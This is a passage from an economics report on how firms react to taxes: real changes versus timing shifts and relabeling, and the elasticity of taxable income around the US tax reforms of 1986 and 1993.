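# Real behavioral responses versus relabeling in firms' reactions to taxes and regulation

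## Real responses, timing shifts and relabeling

A business can respond to a higher tax or a new regulation by changing the activity itself, for example by producing less, hiring fewer people or investing less. Economists call this a real response. It can also carry on as before but move a sale or a payment to an earlier or later date, which is a timing shift. Or it can leave the activity and its date alone and report it under another category, legal form, number or title, which is relabeling. The distinction matters because governments mostly observe what firms report. When taxable profit falls after a tax increase, the firms may have cut production or their accountants may have reclassified some entries, and the consequences for workers and customers are very different.

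Much of the modern interest in the distinction goes back to two large US tax reforms. Congress cut income tax rates in 1981, and in 1986 it cut them again while widening the tax base, the amount to which a tax rate applies. In *Do Taxes Matter?*, the public-finance economist Joel Slemrod (1992) argued that the economy had responded much less than advocates of the cuts had hoped. He also argued that taxes, besides changing the relative prices of things like work and saving, give people reasons to misreport income, time transactions differently and change the legal form of a business.

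### Slemrod's hierarchy

Ten years later, Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, ranked these responses by size and called the ranking a "clear hierarchy". The timing of transactions reacts most. Income shifting (moving income to a tax base with a lower rate) and other financial or "renaming" responses come next. Labor supply, saving and investment react least.

Timing, at the top of the hierarchy, responds strongly to taxes. The 1986 act raised the tax on capital gains (the profit from selling an asset) from January 1, 1987, and investors knew this by the autumn of 1986. Slemrod and Yitzhaki (1999), in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration*, cite a finding that in December 1986 investors realized seven times as much gain on corporate stock as in the previous December. Most of the increase came from investors selling earlier than they otherwise would have. Later work that followed the same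 taxpayers over several years found that the temporary response was much larger than the permanent one. Slemrod says taxes also affect the timing of stock options, marriages and births. He reports a small effect of estate tax changes on the timing of deaths, though he allows that some of it may be a change in the reported date of death.

Relabeling also occurred in the same period. After the 1986 act ended the deduction for interest on consumer loans but kept it for mortgages, many households switched to home equity loans. Slemrod and Yitzhaki also mention anecdotal evidence that, when the United States introduced a tax credit for research, firms described a good deal of their ordinary business activity as having a research component.

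The most likely reason for this order is cost. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, explains that a taxpayer uses each method until removing one more dollar from taxable income costs as much, in fees, trouble or lost output, as the tax it saves. At a tax rate of 20 percent, that limit is 20 cents. An investor can bring forward the sale of many shares before the cost of removing another dollar gets near 20 cents, whereas a firm that closes a production line may reach the limit almost at once.

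*Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation* (Lester and Olbert, 2025), a review of the accounting literature, describes the hierarchy as a sequence in which firms first change the timing of transactions, then recharacterize them through accounting choices, and only then change real activity. This is a stronger claim than Slemrod's ranking by size. On Kopczuk's reasoning, a firm would use every method at once, each up to the point where it is no longer worthwhile.

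The categories can also overlap, as US investment in Puerto Rico shows. For many years, Puerto Rico and the United States left the income of US companies' Puerto Rican affiliates essentially untaxed, so a company with a plant there could use it to book profit earned elsewhere. Slemrod reports a model, estimated on firm-level data, suggesting that this opportunity to relabel profit was the main reason for real US investment on the island. Lester and Olbert describe a general "chicken–egg" problem, in which firms may choose a location and then shift income to it, or shift income first and then build something there to justify it.

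### Avoidance and evasion

Lawyers classify the same behavior by whether it is legal, calling legal reductions of tax avoidance and illegal ones evasion. Slemrod and Yitzhaki quote Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic statement in *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916) that a party on the safe side of the law's line is none the worse legally for using everything the law permits, and that an act condemned as evasion is "on the wrong side of the line". They put real responses in neither category, so a firm that produces less because of a tax is neither avoiding nor evading it. They count retiming as avoidance, but keeping it separate is more useful here because a timing shift normally reverses the following year, while a new label can last as long as the rule does.

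Relabeling can fall on either side of the line because the label a firm chooses may be true, false or arguable. A Texas business tax is an example. The practitioners' magazine The Tax Adviser describes its base as total revenue less the largest of three deductions: cost of goods sold, compensation and benefits, or 30 percent of revenue. An expense can therefore lower the tax if it counts as cost of goods sold, but not if it falls outside the deductible categories. Love, Heiser and Mortenson (2025), in *Tax Avoidance Through Corporate Accounting*, studied the reform that created this difference, which was worth about 1 percent of the expense. They found no discernible change in what firms bought. Firms moved little of their costs into worker compensation, but reclassified enough as cost of goods sold to shrink the tax base by 4 percent.

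Whether a given reclassification was lawful depends on the statute. Section 171.1012 of the Texas Tax Code lists what belongs in cost of goods sold, including labor, materials and handling, and it counts inbound transportation as handling. According to the Texas Comptroller's *Franchise Tax Frequently Asked Questions*, what qualifies depends on this list, not on federal or industry practice. A firm that has always booked freight on its incoming materials as general overhead can therefore lawfully move it into cost of goods sold. If the firm also records the cost of trucking finished goods to customers as inbound freight, it makes a false statement. If one truck carries materials in and finished goods out on the same round trip, the firm has to split the cost, and reasonable people may disagree about how. An aggregate shift of 4 percent could include all three cases, and telling them apart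 would require the invoices.

Slemrod and Yitzhaki give further reasons why the line is hard to draw in practice. Sometimes the law is unclear, and sometimes it is clear but the taxpayer does not know it or the tax authority ignores the activity.

The cost of avoidance, such as an adviser's fee, is also fairly certain, while the cost of evasion depends on whether it is detected. If *t* is the tax rate, *p* the chance of detection and *θ* the fine as a share of the unpaid tax, hiding a dollar of income brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*t* − *pθt*. Slemrod and Yitzhaki use *p* = 0.015 and *θ* = 0.2 for the United States. At a tax rate of 20 percent, these values give a gain of about 19.6 cents on the dollar. They remark that, on such numbers, people should be evading far more than they apparently do. Part of the explanation is that the average audit rate understates the risk of detection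 for wages, which employers report separately, but it is less clear whether that explains all of the restraint.

### One firm, 100 less in reported profit

A firm makes 100 units a year, sells each for 10 and spends 6 per unit on materials and wages. It also spends 100 a year on office costs that it cannot deduct from its taxable profit, which is therefore 1,000 − 600 = 400. The government then permanently raises the tax rate on profit from 10 to 20 percent, and the firm reports 100 less taxable profit, which it can do in three ways.

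A firm can respond to a higher tax rate by producing less. Suppose each of its last 25 units brings in 4 of taxable profit but uses 3.5 worth of the owner's own time and savings, which she cannot deduct. At a tax rate of 10%, she keeps 3.6 per unit, so the units are just worth making. When the rate rises to 20%, she keeps only 3.2 and stops making them.

A firm that keeps its tax accounts on a cash basis counts income when the money arrives, so it can delay income by delaying an invoice. For example, it can deliver an order worth 100 in December and send the bill in January.

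Or it can reclassify an expense, by entering the 100 of office costs as production costs.

| | Units made this year | Revenue on this year's return | Deducted costs | Taxable profit | Tax at 20% | Units made next year | Taxable profit next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 80 | 100 | 400 |
| Produces less | 75 | 750 | 450 | 300 | 60 | 75 | 300 |
| Delays an invoice | 100 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 60 | 100 | 500 |
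| Reclassifies an expense | 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 60 | 100 | 300 |

This year's return shows taxable profit of 300 and tax of 60 in all three cases, but only the production cut takes 25 units away from customers and 150 of income away from workers and suppliers. The delayed invoice raises next year's taxable profit to 500. If the firm delays another invoice of 100 the following December, next year's profit is 400 and the reversal waits until the firm stops delaying invoices. The delay is also worth the least to the owner. She postpones 20 of tax for a year, which earns her 1 at 5 percent interest, though she would gain much more if the tax rate were about to fall.

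The example is enough to define the measure that economists use most. The net-of-tax rate is one minus the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. Here it falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The elasticity of taxable income, as Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, define it, is the percentage change in reported income when the net-of-tax rate rises by 1 percent. With *z* for reported income and *τ* for the marginal tax rate,

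*e* = [(1 − *τ*) / *z*] × [∂*z* / ∂(1 − *τ*)].

A 1 percent rise in the net-of-tax rate would take it from 0.80 to 0.808, not to 0.81. In the example, the net-of-tax rate falls by about 11.1 percent and taxable profit falls by 25 percent, so the elasticity is roughly 2.25. Real estimates are much lower. The elasticity is the same whether the firm cuts production, delays an invoice or relabels profit. Over two years, however, the delayed invoice gives an elasticity of zero, because the firm reports 300 and then 500, which add up to the 800 it would have reported anyway. By construction, the elasticity combines changes in hours, effort, forms of pay, avoidance and evasion. This appeals to economists who want one figure for what a tax costs the economy, but it also means the elasticity can't show what firms did.

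The other lines of the return do help distinguish these responses. In the example, taxable profit stays at 40 percent of revenue after the production cut, but it drops to 33 percent with the delayed invoice and to 30 percent with the relabeled expense. Coles, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?*, applied the same idea to US tax filings by private companies. They assumed that a real contraction shrinks revenue and deductions in proportion, so they treated a fall in the margin as a sign of timing and accounting adjustments. They attribute 0.61 of their overall elasticity of 0.91 to timing and accounting and 0.30 to real changes in the scale of the business.

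That fits Slemrod's hierarchy, which puts real responses at the bottom, but the method combines timing and relabeling, so it can't show whether timing ranks above relabeling. The real response is calculated by subtracting these adjustments from the total, so an error in either estimate carries over to it. The firms studied also have taxable income close to zero, where the tax begins to apply. Coles and colleagues caution that the real response may be larger in the long run, since firms are slow to change their scale.

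### Three ways to tell the responses apart

Most studies do not have output and two years of returns laid out side by side, and researchers rely on comparisons of other kinds.

One method, difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in a group that a rule affects and subtracts the change in a group that it does not affect. In an experiment in Minnesota, the state's revenue department wrote to randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Slemrod reports that low- and middle-income recipients raised their tax payments relative to a control group that got no letter, and that the effect was much stronger among people with self-employment or farm income. High-income recipients reported less tax than their controls, possibly because they saw the letter as the start of a negotiation and the return as an opening bid. When the groups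 are not randomly assigned, the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Another method is to look for bunching at a notch, a threshold at which the total tax or obligation jumps. Suppose firms owe a fee of 1,000 once their annual sales pass 1 million. A firm with sales of 1,000,100 owes the whole fee because of its last 100 in sales. If firms respond, a graph of the number of firms at each level of sales will show a pile just below 1 million and a gap just above it. The height of the pile, compared with a smooth curve or with a group that doesn't face the threshold, measures the response. At a kink, only the tax rate on further dollars changes, so the incentive is weaker; Coles and colleagues used a kink. Bunching is good evidence that firms respond to the threshold, but on its own it doesn't show whether they sold less, billed later or reported a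 false number.

The remaining method is to check a reported figure against a record compiled by someone other than the taxpayer. Employers report the wages they pay, so a worker who understates them is easy to catch, but no third party reports most self-employment income. In its intensive audits for 1988, the US Internal Revenue Service found that taxpayers had reported 99.5 percent of wages and salaries but only 41.4 percent of self-employment income. A gap between the return and the record is direct evidence of misreporting, which researchers can only infer with the other two methods. But the record may also be incomplete, and even intensive audits miss some income from the underground economy.

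### Objective, cheap option or habit

None of these tools identifies what a firm is trying to achieve. A single tax response is weak evidence that paying less tax is a robust objective for the firm, that is, one it would keep pursuing in other ways if one way were closed off or became costly.

Many errors on tax returns are unintentional. Slemrod and Yitzhaki cite figures showing that, among middle-income US taxpayers in 1988, 60 percent understated their tax, 26 percent got it right and 14 percent overstated it. Those who overstated their tax were not minimizing it, and some of those who understated it presumably made mistakes too. These taxpayers were individuals, but Lester and Olbert make a similar point about firms, whose managers do not always optimize on taxes and may have limited awareness of the incentives available.

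The absence of a response is just as hard to interpret. Slemrod's *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* shows that easy avoidance can reduce the real response. In the extreme case where the cost of avoidance depends only on reported income, a tax does not change how much people work, whatever their preferences, apart from the effect of making them poorer. A firm that keeps producing after a tax increase may therefore be insensitive to taxes, or it may be sensitive to them but able to avoid the increase. Researchers generally cannot tell which unless they observe something that changes the cost of avoidance.

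Firms can also respond less to a tax when responding would conflict with another aim. Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, examined a 1987 US tax adjustment tied to book income, the profit that companies report to shareholders. He found no evidence that firms avoided the tax and no significant change in production or investment, and concluded that firms have strong non-tax reasons to report high profits. His elasticity estimate is close to zero but imprecise, with a range from −0.63 to 0.56, so a moderate response remains possible.

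To understand why a firm responds to a tax or rule as it does, it helps to see what it does when the easy response becomes harder or no longer brings any gain. Suppose a tax inspector disallows the example firm's reclassified 100. If the owner then starts billing her December customers in January, and finds another label when the inspector objects to that too, she seems to be pursuing low tax. If she accepts the decision and reports 400, the label was just an easy option. If the government abolishes the tax and her bookkeeper still enters the office costs under production, the entry has become a habit, whatever it was at the start. This year's return would be the same in all three cases.

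## The US tax reforms of 1986 and 1993 and the elasticity of taxable income

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein (1995) argued in *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax* that economists can measure the economic loss from a higher tax rate by how far reported taxable income falls, without knowing which of these responses taxpayers chose. Much of the later research began as an attempt to check his estimates or this argument. Most of it uses personal tax returns, but it still concerns firms because many US businesses report their profit on their owners' returns, and executives can often choose when to take part of their pay.

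### Feldstein's estimates from the 1986 reform

By 1988 the Tax Reform Act of 1986 had cut the top federal rate on personal income from 50 to 28 percent. A taxpayer in the top bracket had kept 50 cents of an extra dollar and now kept 72, a 44 percent rise in the net-of-tax rate. People with lower incomes got smaller cuts. Feldstein (1993), in *The Effect of Marginal Tax Rates on Taxable Income*, used the difference in cuts to estimate how taxable income responds to the net-of-tax rate.

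Feldstein used a public panel of tax returns that follows the same people from year to year, and selected married couples under 65 who had filed jointly in both 1985 and 1988. He excluded capital gains, grouped the couples by their 1985 marginal tax rate, and compared each group's growth in taxable income with the growth in its net-of-tax rate. In the journal version, the net-of-tax rate rose by 12.2 percent in the middle group, 25.6 percent in the high group and 42.2 percent in the highest group. Taxable income rose by 6.2, 21.0 and 71.6 percent, respectively. Between the middle and high groups, income growth differs by 14.8 points and growth in the net-of-tax rate by 13.4 points, for an elasticity of 1.1. Between the high and highest groups, the same calculation gives 50.6 divided by 16.6, or about 3. Feldstein concluded that the elasticity was at least one and could be substantially higher.

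These are very large numbers, and they rest on few people. The whole sample had fewer than 4,000 observations, and Saez and colleagues point out that the top group contained 57 tax returns. Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll (1995) repeated the exercise with a much larger internal US Treasury panel. With the same regression method, the elasticity fell from about 2 to 0.60 when they gave more weight to taxpayers with higher incomes, and to 1.09 when they weighted everyone by population.

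Comparing groups can also exaggerate the response. Suppose a reform raises the net-of-tax rate by 40 percent for the rich and by 20 percent for a comparison group. The rich have an elasticity of 1, so their income grows by 40 percent, and the comparison group does not respond. The method divides a difference of 40 percentage points by a difference of 20 and gives an elasticity of 2, twice the true figure for the rich. Something like this probably happened in 1986. Saez and colleagues calculate an elasticity of 1.36 for the top 1 percent from the change in its share of total income between 1986 and 1988, and a figure close to zero for the next 9 percent, whose rate cut was about half as large.

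Two further problems could bias Feldstein's estimate in opposite directions. Top incomes in the United States were growing faster than others in the 1980s, perhaps for reasons unrelated to tax, and his comparison counts the extra growth as a response to the tax cut. But people with an unusually good year tend to earn less afterward, and because Feldstein grouped people by their position in 1985, this mean reversion would have lowered his estimate. Robert Moffitt and Mark Wilhelm (2000) applied his approach to a household survey and got elasticities between 1.76 and 1.99. In their other regressions, controlling for mean reversion raised the estimates by 0.3 to 0.5. Their survey also recorded hours of work, which tax returns do not. The high earners whose taxable income surged between 1983 and 1989 did not report working more hours. They may have worked harder in the same hours, but the finding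 makes it difficult to attribute most of the surge to extra work.

### Why the cause was supposed not to matter

Feldstein's argument did not depend on the surge in taxable income coming from extra work. Economists had usually judged the harm of an income tax by how much it reduces work. For men of prime working age, they had settled on a labor supply elasticity close to zero, which implied that the harm was small. But taxpayers can also take pay in untaxed benefits, spend more on deductible things or hire an accountant. Feldstein argued that each of these responses is as wasteful as working less, for each dollar by which it lowers taxable income.

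The argument builds on the earlier rule that a taxpayer uses each method until removing another dollar from taxable income would cost as much as the tax it saves. A manager with a marginal tax rate of 35 percent would keep 65 from a job that pays 100. If she is indifferent between taking the job and turning it down, her free time is worth 65 to her. When she turns it down, the economy loses 100 of output and she gains free time worth 65, so the net loss is 35.

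Suppose instead that she does the job and pays an accountant to shelter the 100 from tax. She will pay up to 35 for this. If the last bit of sheltering costs her exactly 35, the economy loses 35 worth of the accountant's time, which could have gone into something useful. The loss is the same as when she turned the job down, and in both cases it equals the tax the government fails to collect.

If the government raises the tax rate slightly, the manager loses approximately the extra tax she would pay if she changed nothing, because the adjustments she makes at the margin leave her about as well off. But the government collects less than that, since her taxable income falls. The shortfall equals the tax rate times the fall in taxable income. Economists call it the deadweight loss, which is what taxpayers lose beyond what the government gains. To calculate it, an analyst can read the tax rate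 from the law and taxable income from the returns, and needs to estimate only the elasticity. Kopczuk calls the idea "almost shocking in its simplicity".

The size of the elasticity matters a great deal for the revenue from taxing high incomes. A higher top rate brings in extra tax only on income above the threshold of the top bracket, but the taxpayer may reduce her whole income in response. Saez and colleagues capture this with a number *a*, the average income of people in the top bracket divided by the part of it above the threshold. For the United States it was about 1.6 in the 2000s. When the government raises the top rate *τ* a little, it loses this fraction of the expected extra revenue:

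[*τ* / (1 − *τ*)] × *e* × *a*.

If the threshold is 100, a value of 1.6 for *a* means that the average top income is about 267, of which 167 lies above the threshold. At a top rate of 35 percent, an increase of one point would raise 1.67 per taxpayer if incomes did not change. But it also lowers the net-of-tax rate from 0.65 to 0.64, or by 1.54 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, income falls by 0.77 percent of 267, which is 2.05. The government loses 35 percent of that, or 0.72, which is about 43 percent of the expected revenue. On the same assumptions, each dollar the government raises costs taxpayers $1.76.

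The rate that raises the most revenue from the top bracket is 1 / (1 + *a* × *e*), where *e* is the elasticity. It is 56 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, 38 percent if it is 1, and 24 percent if it is 2. Feldstein's estimates therefore implied that even the low rates after 1986 might be near or above the revenue-maximizing rate. He applied them to the 1993 increase, which raised the top rate from 31 to 39.6 percent, and predicted that even his lowest elasticity would leave little additional income tax revenue. He put the deadweight loss per dollar of revenue at more than twelve times the classic estimate by the economist Arnold Harberger, and estimated that repealing the 1993 increase would reduce the loss by $24 billion and raise revenue. The journal version of this work, published in 1999, puts the deadweight loss at as much as 30 percent of revenue.

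### Income that moved from corporate to personal returns

The welfare argument assumes that a dollar that leaves taxable income is no longer taxed at all, and that a dollar added to it was previously untaxed. After 1986, this was wrong for much of the income in question.

An ordinary US corporation, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again when they receive dividends. A corporation with few shareholders can instead choose to become an S corporation, which pays no corporate tax and whose owners report the profit on their personal returns. Partnerships are taxed in a similar way, and economists call both forms pass-through businesses. The 1986 act cut the top personal rate from 50 to 28 percent and the corporate rate from 46 to 34 percent. If a company kept a $1 million profit in the business, the tax on it would have been $40,000 higher under the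 S form than under the C form before the reform, and $60,000 lower after it.

Many owners switched their firms to S corporations. Saez and colleagues found that S corporation profit accounted for about a third of the rise in income among the top 0.01 percent of taxpayers between 1986 and 1988. Partnership income also jumped, mostly because the 1986 act stopped wealthy investors from using partnership losses to shelter their other income. In this report's terms, the owners relabeled profit that had previously appeared on corporate returns or been offset by paper losses.

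In 1996 Slemrod showed that changes in the top rate explained almost none of the movement in high earners' share of reported income up to 1985, and that a strong relationship appeared only when he added the years from 1986 to 1990. He thought the reason was the new tax structure, which had changed where high earners had reason to report their income. In *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting Between Corporate and Personal Tax Bases?* (2000), Roger Gordon and Slemrod found that reported personal income rises and reported corporate income falls when the corporate rate goes up relative to the personal rate. Saez and colleagues consider it convincingly established that part of the surge in top incomes after 1986 came from the corporate sector. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth in top wages was a response to tax, or how much of that response was shifting.

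Feldstein dropped taxpayers who reported S corporation income in 1988 but not in 1985, which removed the most obvious switchers. But his sample would still have included couples who moved more business into an S corporation they already owned, and C corporation owners who paid themselves higher salaries in place of corporate profit.

Shifting changes the cost of the tax as well as the interpretation of the elasticity. Suppose $10 of income moves from a base taxed at 30 percent to one taxed at 20 percent. The government loses $3 on the first base and collects $2 on the second, so revenue falls by $1. Looking only at the first base would suggest a loss of $3. If half of the $10 moves to the second base and the rest disappears, the loss is $2. When the first base is taxed at rate *τ* and a fraction *s* of the lost income moves to a base taxed at rate *t*, the government loses *τ* − *s* × *t*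 on each dollar that leaves the first base. In the earlier example with a 35 percent top rate, Saez and colleagues let half of the income move to a base taxed at 30 percent. The share of expected revenue lost drops from 43 to 25 percent, and the revenue-maximizing rate rises from 56 to 62 percent.

After the 1986 reform, income moved from the corporate to the personal tax base. For every $10 of profit that switched, the government gained $2.80 in personal tax at the new top rate and lost $3.40 in corporate tax. In a study of the personal income tax alone, the extra $10 of taxable income would look like a success of the rate cut, even though total revenue fell by $0.60. The loss was larger if the company would otherwise have paid out the profit as dividends.

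Economists disagree about whether Feldstein's method still works after this correction. Kopczuk says the argument holds only for small adjustments and fails when a change in incentives leads taxpayers to move income in one large step, as with the choice of business form after 1986. An owner who saves $60,000 a year by choosing the S form is not close to indifferent. Saez and colleagues argue that switching costs differ between firms, so the aggregate response is smooth and the marginal calculation still applies. That seems reasonable for a small change in rates, which would affect only the firms that were nearly ready to switch. But the 1986 act reversed the sign of the gap for every owner in the top bracket, so Kopczuk's objection is more persuasive in that case.

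In 1964 and 1965 the average marginal tax rate for the top 0.01 percent fell from about 80 to about 65 percent, which raised their net-of-tax rate by 75 percent. This was a larger incentive than either of the 1980s tax cuts provided, yet the group's share of reported income stayed flat through the 1960s and well into the 1970s. Saez and colleagues suggest that personal rates were still too high for the S-corporation form to be attractive. If they are right, owners responded to the gap between the personal and corporate rates and hardly at all to the level of the personal rate. An elasticity estimated from the 1980s would have predicted the 1960s response very poorly.

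### The 1993 increase and the timing of pay

The 1993 reform looks like a cleaner experiment than the 1986 one because Congress raised rates at the top, left the definition of taxable income almost unchanged and barely affected anyone below the top 1 percent. But Bill Clinton had promised the increase in his 1992 campaign, so taxpayers had time between his election in November and the end of the year to collect income at the old rate.

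Saez and colleagues used this episode to show how much estimates of the elasticity depend on the years compared. The estimates below are all for the same reform and the same top 1 percent.

| Comparison | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Share of total income, 1992 and 1993 | 0.45 |
| Income relative to the next 9 percent, 1992 and 1993 | about 1 |
| Income relative to the next 9 percent, 1991 and 1994 | negative |
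| Income relative to the next 9 percent, all years 1991 to 1997 | −0.40 |
| As above, but allowing each group its own trend | 1.33 |
| The same taxpayers, followed from 1992 to 1993 | 1.40 |

High earners moved income into 1992, which made their reported income unusually high that year and unusually low in 1993, so comparing the two years counts the shift twice. Mean reversion adds to the last figure in the table. The top 1 percent of 1992 had an average income of $460,000, and the same people reported $400,000 in 1993. The top 1 percent of 1993, a partly different group, reported $430,000. Half of the apparent $60,000 fall therefore came from selecting people who had a very good 1992.

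In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, Austan Goolsbee (2000) traced much of the movement in taxable income around the 1993 reform to when executives exercised their stock options. He used data from 1991 to 1995 on the pay of the five best-paid executives at each company in three Standard & Poor's indexes, which together cover 1,500 large, medium and small US firms. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares in her company at a fixed price. She normally owes tax on the gain in the year she exercises the option, and within limits she chooses the year. Exercising in December 1992 instead of January 1993 saved $86,000 of income tax on a $1 million gain, but it meant giving up the chance to wait and see whether the share price rose further.

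To separate timing from lasting responses, Goolsbee estimated how executives' pay responds to this year's net-of-tax rate and to next year's. If executives only move income between years, they report more when this year's rate is favorable and less when next year's will be, and the two effects cancel. The sum of the two elasticities therefore measures the longer-run response. Saez and colleagues report that his short-run elasticities were often well above 1, while the longer-run ones were mostly close to zero and at most 0.4. Stock options were the most responsive part of pay. Without them, the short-run and longer-run elasticities were both about 0.14.

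A timing shift also reduces revenue, by the same arithmetic as a shift between tax bases. When an executive moves 100 of income from 1993 to 1992, the government loses 39.6 in 1993 and gains 31 in 1992. An economist who studies 1993 alone sees a loss of 39.6, but the net loss is 8.6, or slightly less after counting a year's interest on the tax collected early.

Goolsbee's result does not hold for executive pay in general. Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman (2000) used similar data for chief executives in the 1980s and did not find the same contrast. Their short-run elasticities were small and often slightly negative, and their longer-run estimates for the 1986 reform were between 0.30 and 0.55. Neither study covers more than a few years after a reform. Top incomes rose steeply from 1994 to 2000 while the top rate hardly changed. Tax may have had little to do with this rise, or the cuts of the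 1980s may still have been having a delayed effect. Saez and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which from a single country's history.

Firms can retime purchases as easily as executives retime pay. Donald Trump promised higher tariffs in his 2024 campaign and announced the broadest of them on April 2, 2025. Importers generally owe the duty in force when goods enter the country, so a company with money and warehouse space could save by ordering early. According to official statistics, US imports of goods and services reached about $419 billion in March 2025, a monthly record at the time, then fell by roughly a sixth in April. An economist comparing only these two months would see a very large response, but much of it came from firms stocking up in advance. Some of the April drop was presumably a real response from companies that canceled orders because the goods had become too expensive.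 Economists can separate the two effects only after importers have used up their stocks, and repeated tariff changes in 2025 made even that difficult.

### Fines, mistaken beliefs and bargaining over pay

Shifting affects the revenue side of Feldstein's calculation, while another objection concerns the claim that a sheltered dollar always wastes an amount equal to the tax rate. Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, accepted that taxpayers compare the cost of sheltering income with the tax they save, but noted that part of the cost may be a payment to somebody else. If the manager who pays 35 percent tax hides 100 of income and expects to pay 35 in fines, she loses 35 and the government gains it. The economy loses only whatever effort went into hiding the money.

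Chetty adds that some people overestimate the cost of evasion and avoidance. A taxpayer who believes that sheltering another 100 would cost her 35 will stop there, even if the true cost is 10. If a higher tax rate then leads her to shelter that 100, the economy loses 10, not 35.

The correction is a weighted average. If *μ* is the real resource cost of sheltering one more dollar as a share of the tax it saves, the elasticity that matters for deadweight loss is roughly

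*μ* × (elasticity of taxable income) + (1 − *μ*) × (elasticity of total earned income).

When *μ* is 1, all the cost is real waste and Feldstein's formula holds, and when it is 0, only changes in what people actually earn matter. If the taxable income elasticity is 0.5, the earned income elasticity is 0.1, and a quarter of the cost is real, the relevant elasticity is 0.2. Applying Chetty's formula therefore requires separating real responses from reporting responses, which Feldstein's method was supposed to make unnecessary.

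Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Jorge Martinez-Vazquez and Klara Sabirianova studied Russia's change to a flat income tax in 2001 by comparing what households said they earned with what they spent. After the rate cut, households reported more income but did not consume significantly more, which suggests that most of the response came from people who stopped hiding income. They concluded that the economy gained substantially less from the reform than the taxable income elasticity implied. Their sample was fairly small and did not capture the top of the income distribution well, where the rate cuts were largest.

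It is less clear how well the argument about fines fits the United States. As Saez and colleagues summarize Chetty's result, expected fines exactly offset the tax lost at the margin for an evader who does not mind risk. The audit rate and penalty quoted earlier are far too low for that, so something else must be discouraging evasion. If it is an exaggerated fear of audits, Chetty's point about mistaken beliefs applies and the efficiency loss is small. If it is guilt or the trouble of running a business in cash, the loss is real and Feldstein's formula is more accurate.

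Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2014), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, divided the overall elasticity into real economic activity, avoidance and bargaining. Real activity includes working longer hours or investing more in a career, while avoidance includes the timing shifts and relabeling of the 1986 and 1993 episodes. Bargaining also responds to tax rates, because an executive has little reason to press her board for another million when the top rate is 80 percent, but much more reason when it is 30 percent. If she wins a raise without producing more, the money comes from shareholders or other employees, and her taxable income rises without any increase in the economy's output.

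The split matters for policy even when the total elasticity stays the same. With a total elasticity of 0.5 and *a* at 1.5, Piketty and his colleagues calculate a best top rate of 57 percent if the response is entirely real. If 0.2 is real and 0.3 is avoidance, with the avoided income still taxed at 20 percent, the best rate is 62 percent. If the 0.3 is bargaining instead, it is 83 percent, because a high rate then also discourages people from taking income from others. They support the bargaining account with evidence that the rich countries that cut top rates most saw the largest gains in top income shares but did not grow noticeably faster. This evidence is suggestive at best, since countries differ in many other ways and slow growth may itself lead a government to cut taxes. Japan cut its top rates sharply without a comparable surge in top incomes.

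### What the later estimates show

In their 2012 survey, Saez and colleagues put the most reliable longer-run estimates of the elasticity between 0.12 and 0.4. Their formula gives a revenue-maximizing top rate of about 61 percent at an elasticity of 0.4, far above any rate that Feldstein's figures imply. They also say there are no convincing estimates of the truly long-run elasticity. The range therefore describes responses over a few years, and high rates might still slowly change which careers people choose or how much wealth they build up.

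Estimates vary partly because economists define income differently. Gruber and Saez (2002), who studied the reforms of the 1980s, found an elasticity of about 0.4 for taxable income but only 0.12 for a broader measure that ignores most deductions. The elasticity was about 0.65 for taxpayers who itemized their deductions, while the others did not respond measurably. This suggests that much of the response consisted of larger deductions. Taxpayers can increase their deductions by giving more to charity, which is a real change in behavior, or by reclassifying spending they would have done anyway.

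Kopczuk found in 2005 that people with no access to deductions would not respond to tax rates, and that the response grew with the share of income they could deduct. Closing a loophole therefore lowers the elasticity. A legislature that keeps the loophole and cuts the rate because the measured elasticity is high is treating a result of its own tax rules as a fixed trait of taxpayers.

The estimates also vary widely with the income cutoff and the period studied. In the same work, Kopczuk changed only the minimum income for inclusion in the sample. The elasticity was 2.3 with no minimum, 0.36 with a minimum of $10,000, 0.82 with a minimum of about $21,000, and essentially zero with a minimum of $30,000. Seth Giertz applied Gruber and Saez's approach to the 1990s and got about half the figure for the 1980s.

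Researchers have tried to explain this spread by analyzing the estimates themselves. In 2009, Chetty combined most of the existing studies and argued that ordinary frictions, such as the difficulty of changing jobs or learning the new rates, could explain why they disagree. He argued that large, well-publicized reforms are more informative than small ones because people ignore small changes. Carina Neisser's *The Elasticity of Taxable Income: A Meta-Regression Analysis* (2021) covers a larger and more recent set of studies. She found that the estimates vary systematically with country, period and statistical method, and that selective reporting distorts the published record in a direction that depends on whether a study measures income before or after deductions.

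Neither exercise solves the problem that the 1986 reform exposed. Slemrod wrote in 1998 that researchers should study corporate and personal taxable income together, added up over time. Kopczuk wrote in 2025 that this still holds, and that the biggest weakness of empirical work on taxable income is its failure to deal adequately with interactions between tax bases. The obstacle is partly a lack of data, since tax authorities rarely link a person's return to those of the companies she owns, and linking either to sales taxes is harder still. Even with perfect records, a researcher would have to decide how to treat a company's workers, who may bear some of its tax, and income that moves to another state or country.

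Kopczuk proposes that researchers measure how total tax revenue, rather than taxable income, responds over time. If a government taxes corporate profit and wages at different rates, total revenue would show how much it lost when income moved from one to the other. Revenue would not show whether the firm had changed its operations. For that, researchers need firms' records of sales, investment or employment before and after the change, which economists had when Kansas stopped taxing the profits of pass-through businesses in 2013.

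## Kansas exempts business income from tax, 2012 to 2017

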